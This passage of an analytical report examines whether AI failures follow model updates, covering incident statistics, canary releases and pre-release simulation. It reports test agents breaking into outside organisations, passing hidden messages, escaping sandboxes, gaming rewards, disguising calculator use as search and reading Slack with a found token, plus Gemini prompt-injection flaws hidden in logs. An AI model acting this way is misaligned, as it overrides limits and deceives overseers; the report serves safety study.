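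Some of these incidents went unnoticed for months. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes another OpenAI case, in which an agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

| Developer and target | First intrusion | Developer learned of it | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Australian portal | 18 June | no public date | 24 September |
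| Anthropic, three organisations | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | late July | 18 September |
| Meta, one company | no public date | no public date | 5 August |

Hugging Face noticed the intruders in its own systems and went public on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security alert. OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw some of this, as well as forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that team had seen. They rebuilt the package service, which happened to wipe the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and the agents built a new message board within days.

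The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The publicly described cases are therefore probably a small part of the total.

### Whether a new model in testing is itself a change

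None of these break-ins followed a model update in a product. But testing a new model still means running new weights on a company's systems, and that model can behave in ways earlier ones didn't.

There is decent evidence that new weights contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found that, over a training run that fed into the research model, agents increasingly sent each other unauthorised messages and tried to probe the systems around them. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

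Anthropic tested a similar idea by further training one of its models on 80 practice environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model without the extra training didn't misbehave to the same degree. This before-and-after comparison shows that training alone can produce the tendency to misbehave.

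The Irregular cases fit this explanation less well. Models from different developers failed in similar ways within a few months of each other, and the common factor was the test environment. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, that didn't require the latest hacking skills. Newer models also behaved better in some respects. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Claude models involved, kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real, while the newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents, but nothing in them suggests that an older model would have been safer.

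Counting every new model in testing as an update would also make the clustering question nearly meaningless. Developers run these tests largely because a model is new, so almost any accident during testing will come soon after a new model arrives, whatever caused it. Running an older model in the same faulty environment would be a better way to check whether the new model contributed to the accident.

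The Hugging Face case is best explained by a combination of new weights and a test with too few safeguards. The Irregular cases look more like faults already in the test environments, which caused harm once a capable model searched for a way to finish its task.

### What would have stopped the break-ins

OpenAI had no released version of its research model to revert to. It could have used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but Sol agents also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Removing the research model would have reduced the damage but would not have made the test safe. In the Irregular cases, closing the internet connection would have helped far more than changing the model.

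A developer can still roll back during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, because the model had learned to game its rewards. It was writing notes to a "reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one, and padding its answers with caveats to score well on honesty. Anthropic changed the practice environments before continuing. The rollback worked because someone was watching the training closely enough to notice the problem.

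OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in, which had much weaker monitoring. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, its chance of including at least one of the six bad ones would have been

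1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more often than not. Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches its internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Close monitoring has also caught problems in internal use. OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

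OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back a large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's emergency shutdown also failed, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The 20 September date comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Reuters report carried by KSL dates the escape to 2 September, but TechSpot's date fits the start of the pause better.

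The second escape came less than a month after the large run restarted under stricter controls, so the first pause hadn't closed every gap. When OpenAI resumed training after that, it no longer allowed frontier models internet access while they trained. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

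Unlike a rollback, a pause stops the harm whichever model is at fault, while engineers repair the environment. OpenAI has also begun to treat training as needing its own approval. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the pause ended, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would add a safety check well before the release decision that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

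### Misuse, and weaknesses that outsiders find

Some failures begin when someone looks for one. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) describes three flaws in Google's Gemini products that the security company Tenable published in September 2025. They affected Gemini's browsing tool, its personalised search, and Cloud Assist, which helps engineers run services on Google's cloud. All three allowed prompt injection, and attackers could have used them to steal a user's location and saved information, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025).

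With Cloud Assist, an attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary web request to a company's service, which would record the request in its logs. If an engineer later asked Gemini to explain that log entry, Gemini would read the hidden instructions and might follow them. Google didn't have to change anything for the attack to start working.

Tenable may have announced the flaws long after Google introduced them. Each flaw probably arrived with a feature, so a change in the broad sense was part of the underlying cause. But the trigger was outside Google, and searching for updates in the week before the announcement would turn up nothing useful.

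Restoring older Gemini weights would probably not have helped much, because an older model connected to the same logs and web pages could also have followed instructions hidden in them. Switching off the affected features would have worked, but users would have lost them, and Google was able to fix the flaws instead. User complaints are a poor warning of this kind of fault, because people whose data leaks may never find out. Google would have had a better chance of spotting an attack by checking what information Gemini's tools sent out and where, or of finding the flaws first by inviting outsiders to attack the products.

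Misuse is even less likely to show up as a regression, because the model may be working exactly as its user wants. In May 2026 Google reported that criminal hackers had used AI to find a software flaw and turn it into a weapon (Pan, *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*). Comparing the quality of a model's answers before and after a release won't detect users like these, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests. OpenAI responds to serious violations by closing the account, banning the person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Rolling back to an older model would take away the newest model's extra skill from everyone, including people who use it to fix flaws, and the criminals could switch to another company's model.

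New versions can still cause a wave of misuse by making new kinds of attack possible. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations because the model was so good at hacking, according to Fortune (2026). If a company released such a model to everyone and attacks then surged, the harm would cluster around an update even though the model had got better at doing what users asked.

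## Counting incidents: is there a cluster?

Many of the failures described so far followed a change, but in a product that changes often, some failures will follow a change by chance. To test for a cluster, an investigator has to compare how often failures begin soon after a change with how often they begin at other times. This requires the date each incident began and the date each change reached users. The investigator also has to set the length of the window, the period that counts as "soon after" a change, ideally before looking at the data.

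### The rate ratio

The result of the comparison is a *rate ratio*:

rate ratio = (incidents per day inside the windows) / (incidents per day outside them)

A ratio of 1 means that incidents are no more common after changes than at other times.

Suppose a company updates its model every 30 days and the investigator chooses a seven-day window. The windows then cover 7/30 of all days, or 23%. If 60% of incidents begin inside them, the ratio is

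(60 / 7) / (40 / 23) ≈ 4.9

Incidents therefore begin nearly five times as often in the week after an update. At the rate of the other 23 days, any week would have about 12% of the incidents (7 × 40 / 23 ≈ 12), so the excess that updates might explain is about 48%, rather than the full 60%.

With few incidents, the ratio is very rough. If the 60% were six incidents out of ten, the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 17.

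Frequent changes can make the test impossible. With weekly updates, every day falls inside a seven-day window after an update, so every failure follows a change and no other days are left for comparison. The software around a model often changes even faster, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues found for coding harnesses. A one-day window would cover only 14% of the time under weekly updates, but it would miss slower faults. The routing error in Claude's servers in August 2025 had been live for 24 days before its effects grew.

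Usage also varies from day to day. At Microsoft, Chen and colleagues found that incidents rose to nearly ten times their GPT-3.5-era level after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They attributed the rise to the millions of people who had started using GPT models. A daily count of incidents would show a cluster after GPT-4 even if the service failed no more often per request. Counting incidents per million requests would solve this, but outsiders rarely know how many requests a service handles.

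### What the public records contain

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public archive of harm involving AI, has a date for each incident but no field for what changed beforehand. *Editorial and Research Guide* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists its main fields as the date, the developer, the organisation or person using the system, who was harmed, and which systems were involved. Editors can name a model among the systems, but the database has no separate field for its version.

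Testing for clustering also requires the date the system began to misbehave, which may be months before the recorded date. Editors record the day the harm occurred, if they know it. Otherwise they use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, or, as a last resort, the date an article appeared.

The database also normally excludes routine outages, degraded performance and errors that stay inside testing, so Claude Code's problems in the spring and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not qualify. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, and that incident counts don't give safety rates without a measure of exposure.

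In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the fields of this database with those of the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. In September 2024 the two held 759 and 1,009 incidents respectively. Both recorded dates, but neither had a field for the AI application's version or the incident's cause.

MIT researchers used a language model to classify every record in the AI Incident Database by cause, including whether the harm arose before or after deployment, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*. The project's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only 2% as arising before deployment. The post-deployment category doesn't distinguish a failure one day after an update from one a year later.

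The MIT results show that a test for clustering should not use the whole database. The classifier marked 51% of incidents as intentional, and about half involved systems that generate video, voices or images. A fraudster who clones someone's voice has little reason to do it in the week after an update, so including these cases would hide a cluster of malfunctions.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor collects news events about AI, and language models use a summary of each to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident's trigger, such as a model update, would appear there only if journalists had discovered it and the summary mentioned it.

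A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), requires a field for how an AI agent failed, and marks a field as missing when the evidence doesn't support an entry. But how an agent failed, such as by obeying instructions hidden in a web page, is different from what triggered the failure, such as a model update.

Company status pages give the most precise times for incidents. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collected all 542 incident reports published by the end of August 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personas. A report typically gives the time when staff began to investigate, which for an outage is close to the real start. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, users' complaints began to climb about half an hour before OpenAI started investigating.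 When the quality of answers declines, it can take weeks for an investigation to start.

Only about 6% of the reports included a postmortem, so the trigger is usually unknown. OpenAI wrote one for 29 of its 365 incidents and Anthropic for two of its 141. The availability figures don't help isolate a model version either, because OpenAI combines them across all models and types of error.

### What studies of AI services found

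People inside a company can see much more than the public databases record. The two Microsoft studies introduced earlier used internal records and came closer to sorting incidents by trigger, though neither did so directly.

| Study | Sample | Evidence that a change was involved | Failures of answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Severe incidents at Microsoft, June 2020 to February 2024 (number withheld) | Engineers rolled back 15.2% | 14.5%, including faulty filters |
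| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, April to June 2025 | Two classified as rollout problems | About 3% |
| Chu and colleagues | 542 public reports from three companies, to August 2024 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

In Chen and colleagues' sample, 49.8% of the incidents involved slow or failing services, and 35.7% involved failed deployments, such as a customer's customised model that never went live. The rest involved poor or inappropriate responses (10.7%) or malfunctioning filters (3.8%).

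Rollbacks restored earlier software in 8.9% of incidents and earlier settings in 6.3%. Other changes probably caused incidents that engineers fixed in a different way. For example, 12.7% of incidents came from operators' errors, such as introducing an outdated component, and engineers could fix some of those without a rollback.

Ranganathan and colleagues attribute about 20% of their 156 incidents to infrastructure failures, 16% to model configuration faults, 4% to operational failures and the rest to the inference engine. Only six incidents were operational failures, and two of them happened during rollouts. But changes probably contributed to more than two incidents. About eight of the infrastructure failures came from misconfigured deployment templates, and about 20 of the configuration faults involved request headers, which the researchers link to rollouts. If all of these followed a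 change, the total, including the two during rollouts, would be about 30 incidents, or 19%.

That is close to Chen and colleagues' 15.2%, and both are far below the roughly 70% at Google. But the figures aren't really comparable, because Google's engineers recorded the trigger of each outage, while the Microsoft studies recorded causes and repairs. For example, an inference engine that crashed because of a new release would count as an engine failure in Ranganathan and colleagues' study.

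Differences in method also help explain why the studies disagree about answer quality. Chen and colleagues sorted incidents by both symptom and cause, while Ranganathan and colleagues sorted them only by cause. Their 3% covers only invalid output caused by misconfiguration, so an answer garbled by an overloaded engine would be counted in another category.

Neither study covers most of what matters for safety, because harmful advice doesn't show up as a server error. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that send requests to several AI providers, concludes that the most dangerous failures are overwhelmingly silent, meaning they produce no error.

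Chu and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether changes cause incidents. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays, and incidents at both companies and at Character.AI peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers probably make most of their changes at these times, but customers also do most of their work then. Character.AI's users mostly come for leisure, and its incidents were less common on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Its engineers presumably keep office hours too, which suggests that heavy use, rather than changes, explains the weekday pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Character.AI had only 36 reports, too few to be confident.

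Incidents also cluster for reasons unrelated to any particular update. At OpenAI, weeks with many incidents tended to follow other weeks with many, a pattern detectable up to 12 weeks back. A single fault can also affect several products, and 72% of Anthropic's incidents hit three services. Treating each affected service as an independent incident would make a rate ratio look far more certain than it is.

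### The known cases by trigger

The cases in the earlier sections have better evidence about triggers than most database entries, because in many of them the developer investigated and published an explanation. The table sorts 20 of these cases. It leaves out failures during training, regressions that appeared only in published test scores, and cases such as Grok's racist posts of March 2026, where too little is known about what came before.

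| Trigger | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025); the withdrawn o4-mini update (June 2025); OpenAI's goblin habit (2025–26); GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026, never released) | 4 |
| Prompt | Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump (February 2025); its "white genocide" replies (May 2025); Claude Code's length limit (April 2026) | 3 |
| Surrounding software or settings | Grok's antisemitic posts (July 2025); three bugs in Claude's servers (August 2025); Claude Code's lower effort and its lost reasoning (March 2026); GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning setting (early 2026) | 7 |
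| New feature | Image editing by Grok on X (December 2025) | 1 |
| No change to a product | Harm in long ChatGPT conversations; break-ins by OpenAI's agents during tests; break-ins by other developers' models during tests; prompt injection flaws in Gemini; hackers' use of AI to find a software flaw | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The software update behind Grok's July posts caused harm by changing the bot's instructions, so it could go under prompts. The image-editing launch widened access to an ability Grok already had. New weights contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face, although no product had changed. The trigger of the compiler bug, one of the Claude server bugs, is inferred from its timing.

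By this count, 15 of the 20 cases (75%) followed a change of some kind. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as one case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether repeated occurrences of the same failure, or harm to many people from one model, should count as one incident or many.

Users experienced the three Claude server bugs as one decline and the three Claude Code changes as another. Counting each set as one case reduces the cases that followed a change from 15 to 11. Counting the break-ins by victim raises the cases without a change from five to 12, because the publicly described ones hit nine organisations. With both adjustments, 11 of 23 cases (48%) followed a change. Counting every organisation that OpenAI has notified about its agents would reduce that share much further.

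### Which failures become known

The 20 cases are also far from a random sample, because companies are more likely to explain a fault they can reverse. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o and xAI deleted the old instructions, each could report a definite cause and a repair. A weakness that has been in every version is harder to explain and more awkward to admit.

Explanations of any kind are rare. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 (5%) were tagged with a response from a developer, a deployer or anyone else.

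If companies are even moderately more likely to explain failures they can fix by reversing a change, changes can appear to cause most failures when they don't. Suppose 20 failures follow changes and 20 don't, and companies explain half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public then sees ten explanations that blame a change and two that don't, so changes appear to be responsible for 83% of failures when the true share is 50%. The break-ins of 2026 don't fit this pattern, since several developers described them without having a release to reverse. But those developers may have had other reasons to disclose them, because outside organisations had been attacked and Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did.

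Users and journalists also look harder for faults after an announcement. If people are twice as likely to report a fault in the week after a launch as at other times, the rate ratio will be 2 even when faults begin at a steady rate through the month. A measured ratio of 4.9 would then reflect a true ratio of about 2.5.

Unannounced changes have the opposite effect, because the failures that follow them seem unrelated to any update. In the earlier example with an update every 30 days, suppose the company announces only every other update. The investigator then treats the week after each unannounced update as an ordinary week, which raises the apparent background rate and lowers the ratio from 4.9 to about 3.2. GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning setting was one such change until OpenAI disclosed it.

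Harm that develops slowly may have no meaningful start date. Adam Raine died about two weeks after OpenAI's late-March 2025 update to GPT-4o. If the case is dated by his death, it falls outside a seven-day window but inside a three-week one. Neither result means much, because his conversations with ChatGPT about suicide had begun months earlier. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording that the date is uncertain in cases like this, which is more honest but leaves the investigator without a date to use in the calculation. Leaving such cases out biases the sample towards sudden failures, which are the easiest to link to a change.

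Nobody knows how large each bias is, so we can't correct for them. In the table, the biases towards finding a cluster probably outweigh the others, because its cases are mostly ones that someone managed to explain.

### The broad and narrow answers

The evidence gives qualified support to the broad claim that failures follow changes of any kind. Changes clearly cause a good number of failures. For several cases in the table, the evidence includes experiments as well as dates. xAI and Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and found the lines responsible. But these companies change their products constantly and don't publish a list of the changes that did no harm, so outsiders can't calculate how much more likely a failure is after a change than at any other time.

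The evidence is weaker on the narrow question of whether failures follow new weights. Only four of the 20 cases followed new weights, and of those only GPT-4o's flattery caused serious public concern. New weights do make some behaviour worse, as safety scores in OpenAI's system cards fell about as often as they rose. But most of those declines never became known as incidents, either because they were small or nobody noticed their effects.

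GPT-4o is a rare case where we can count the harmless updates too. OpenAI withdrew one of the model's five major updates, but a sample that small is compatible with a true withdrawal rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. It is also weak evidence about other models, and the March update may not have been harmless either.

### Who could run a proper test

Developers could calculate the rate ratio themselves, because they know when they changed each part of a product and can search old conversations for the first sign of a fault. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that public databases contain only what someone has reported or volunteered, whereas developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems.

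Regulators may get some of this information. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's templates for serious incidents have fields for the start, end and detection dates, and for software versions. The end date could mean either the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Sidhu and colleagues' own template would be better for this purpose. It requires the model version and has a space for that version's release date, and reporters must mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. With those entries, a regulator could see how long after a release each incident began, which is most of the information needed to answer the narrow question.

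The broad question needs more data, because a prompt can change while the model version stays the same, and the template has no field for recent changes. But Sidhu and colleagues separately recommend that companies keep a time-stamped log of changes to the model, its safety layers and the tools it can use. A regulator with that log and the incident reports could calculate the ratio for both questions, as long as the log included changes that caused no incidents and the regulator had some measure of how much people used the product each day.

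## Testing a new version before and during its rollout

A developer can test a new version on stored material before anyone uses it, and then run a canary release, which gives the version to a small share of users first. Canary releases are very useful for ordinary online services. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) reports that Waze, Google's navigation app, estimated that canary releases could prevent about a quarter of its incidents. Canary releases work less well for a chatbot's behaviour, mainly because the worst answers are rare and don't look like errors.

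### How a software canary works

In Google's account, the part of the service that gets the new version is the canary and the rest is the control. A typical canary runs like this:

1. A load balancer sends a small share of requests, say 5%, to the new version.
2. Monitoring software records a few chosen metrics separately for each version. If the new version fails 20% of its requests, the service as a whole fails only about 1%, which can pass for ordinary noise. Split by version, the difference is obvious.
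3. If the canary does much worse than the control, the software pauses the rollout and restores the old version, or calls an engineer.
4. If the two look alike, the new version gets a larger share.

Google suggests using at most about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. For a website, the best are usually failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting anyone, and engineers soon ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms. The first stage should be small and use only metrics that reveal obvious problems such as crashes. Later stages can be larger and use subtler metrics.

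The canary also has to run long enough to cover a fair sample of what users do. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because when two overlap, engineers can't easily tell which change affected the metrics. Long canaries are therefore difficult for a company that changes its product constantly. At least one of the coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied averaged more than two releases a day, which leaves only hours for each canary.

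### Where this fits a chatbot badly

Harmful answers don't trigger error codes, so counting them requires reading the conversations. At this scale, that means using another AI model as a grader.

The choice of metric matters even more. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update was in effect a canary, and the comparison itself seems to have worked. But its metrics favoured flattery, so an automatic rule based on them would have let the rollout continue.

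Conversations also make it hard to keep the canary and control groups separate. Google describes a user whose first request goes to the canary, and whose second request, changed by the canary's reply, goes to the control. In a chatbot this could happen at every turn, because each reply depends on the earlier ones. If the new version has been flattering someone, the old version may well continue in the same tone, making the control look worse than it should. The developer can avoid this by keeping each user on one version for the whole canary, including any conversations that the product's memory carries over.

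Testing before and during a rollout will largely miss harm that builds up over months, as in the lawsuits about long ChatGPT conversations. A week-long canary release would include only a small part of a user's conversations over that time.

### How many conversations a canary needs

The number depends mostly on how common the fault is. The table uses invented rates and assumes the developer wants a 90% chance of catching the fault and no more than about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

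| Fault | Old version | New version | Conversations with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | 0.1% | 20% | 11 |
| Flattering answers | 10% | 15% | about 750 |
| Harmful answers | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 400,000 or more |

In the first row, one request in five fails, so 11 requests have a 91% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.8^11 ≈ 0.91). In the second row, the control group is the same size as the test group. A few hundred conversations would therefore have been enough to detect a moderate rise in GPT-4o's flattery, if OpenAI had been measuring it.

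Suppose first that the developer knows the old rate of harmful answers exactly. In 400,000 conversations, it should expect four harmful answers if nothing has changed and 12 if the rate has tripled. It could set an alarm to go off at eight. An unchanged version would reach eight by chance about 5% of the time, and the worse version about 91% of the time. With only 200,000 conversations and the alarm set at five, the chance of catching the worse version drops to about 71%.

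In practice the old rate comes from the past, when users may have behaved differently. A control group running at the same time solves this, but then chance affects both counts. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (4 / 100,000) / (2 / 100,000)² ≈ 860,000

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 1.282 sets the chance of detection at 90%. The 4 is the sum of the two rates, and the 2 is their difference. Another common approximation gives 800,000, so the answer is between 800,000 and 900,000. The developer can expose fewer people to the new version by grading more control conversations. With ten control conversations for each canary conversation, the canary needs fewer than 450,000 conversations.

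A service with 10 million conversations a day could send 1% of them to the canary, which would handle 900,000 conversations in nine days. Over that time, the tripled rate would produce 27 harmful answers instead of nine. If everyone had the new version, it would produce 2,700 instead of 900. The canary therefore prevents most of the extra harm, but 18 more people still get a harmful answer while the developer tests the new version. A service a hundredth of that size would need two and a half years to test 900,000 conversations at the same 1%.

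Mistakes by the grader make this far worse. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Every 100,000 conversations then bring about 100 false flags, and the developer has to tell 101 flags from 103:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (102 / 100,000) / (2 / 100,000)² ≈ 22 million

That assumes the old version's rate is known. A comparison with an equal control group needs about 44 million in each group, which would take the 1% canary well over a year.

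Checking the flagged conversations a second time fixes this fairly easily. This grader produces only about 400 false flags in 400,000 conversations, and a few people (or a slower, more careful model) could check them all in a day or two. With those mistakes removed, 400,000 conversations are enough again. A second check can't recover harmful answers that the grader missed, though, so if the grader misses half of them, the developer needs twice as many conversations.

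Watching many behaviours at once also requires a larger sample. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5% across 20 behaviours, the developer has to set a stricter alarm threshold for each, which nearly doubles the sample needed. Some answers, however, are serious enough to act on after a single case. If the new version helps one person plan a suicide, the developer should stop and investigate without waiting for seven more cases.

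### Replaying past conversations

Google describes a method called *traffic teeing*, in which engineers send a copy of each live request to the new version and discard its responses. This lets them compare the two versions without exposing users to the new one. With a chatbot, the comparison only works for one reply at a time, because the user's next message responds to what the old version wrote.

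OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method that OpenAI uses with stored conversations. Engineers take recent conversations, delete the old model's last reply and have the candidate model write a new one. Graders count known kinds of bad behaviour in the new replies, and an automated audit searches for unfamiliar ones. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how well the earlier counts predicted the model's behaviour.

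The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report on 13 cases in which a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, built from conversations that earlier models handled badly, were right in seven, about as many as random guessing would get.

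On average, however, the simulation was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods for GPT-5.4, and the simulation was closer on 11 of 20 behaviours. Most rates had barely moved, so assuming no change worked well. But developers run these tests to find the rates that do move, and on those the simulation did better in eight of 11 cases.

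Its least accurate forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a later test showed that the automated audit would have found it before that release. So the method seems better at detecting a behaviour than at estimating how common it is.

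Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated system and the real one. Without those differences, the biggest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, according to Williams and colleagues. A developer can reduce the problem by running the old and new models through the same simulation, since many of its flaws will affect both.

Some limits are harder to fix. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. The study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it would have missed a fault confined to those. Old conversations also come from people using the old model, so they don't include requests for things only the new version can do.

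Regenerating a single reply may also understate faults that compound over a conversation. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its forecasts in early experiments. That is reassuring for ordinary conversations, but it is weak evidence about the rare ones in which a model and a user reinforce each other's ideas for weeks.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When OpenAI tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. An outside auditor could still pick the better-behaved of two models more often than by guessing.

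### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent also runs commands, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model make up the result of each command. To make the results realistic, OpenAI gives this simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was then, examples of past commands and their results, and read-only access to some services. With these resources, a judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

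Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff through both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
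| Signs in the reasoning of suspecting a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The gap at level 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since (73 − 34) / √(73 + 34) ≈ 3.8, nearly twice the usual threshold. But one kind of misbehaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, became more common with GPT-6 Astra. In one task, a user asked the model to look into duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret token in the settings and used the token to read Slack messages, with no sign that the user had allowed this.

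Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for misbehaviour that is part of a larger plan. When a test of n tasks finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one case in every 18,000 tasks. At that rate, an agent that handles millions of tasks would produce hundreds of cases.

The simulation was also less convincing than the earlier one. The judge mistook its sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time. OpenAI treats the result as evidence more about use by its own staff than about use by customers, who give the model different work.

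### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Developers can also try to predict what will happen at a scale nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets a safe answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. If the developer measures that chance for each question, even a test with no failures provides useful information.

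Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest chances, and these grow in a fairly regular way as the number of questions increases. If p is the highest chance expected among n questions, then roughly

−log(−log p) = a + b × log n

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten riskiest questions in the test and then extend the line.

If the chance is 1 in 10^k, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds.

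| Questions | k | Highest chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no dangerous answers. But according to the forecast, 100,000 questions would probably include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, and a determined person can easily try 60 times.

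Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, among other things. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. In a broader set of tests, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an AI model look safer than it is.

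A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can't detect a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 3 per 100,000. The method is more useful when a behaviour never appeared in testing and the developer needs to know whether it will appear at all. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Because only ten questions determine the line, one unusual question can shift the forecast a lot.

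### Models that notice they are being tested

Replayed conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests than conversations from traditional test sets. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, the model labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and nearly all of those from traditional test sets. This is one of the best arguments for replay, since a model that behaves well only during tests would pass most other checks.

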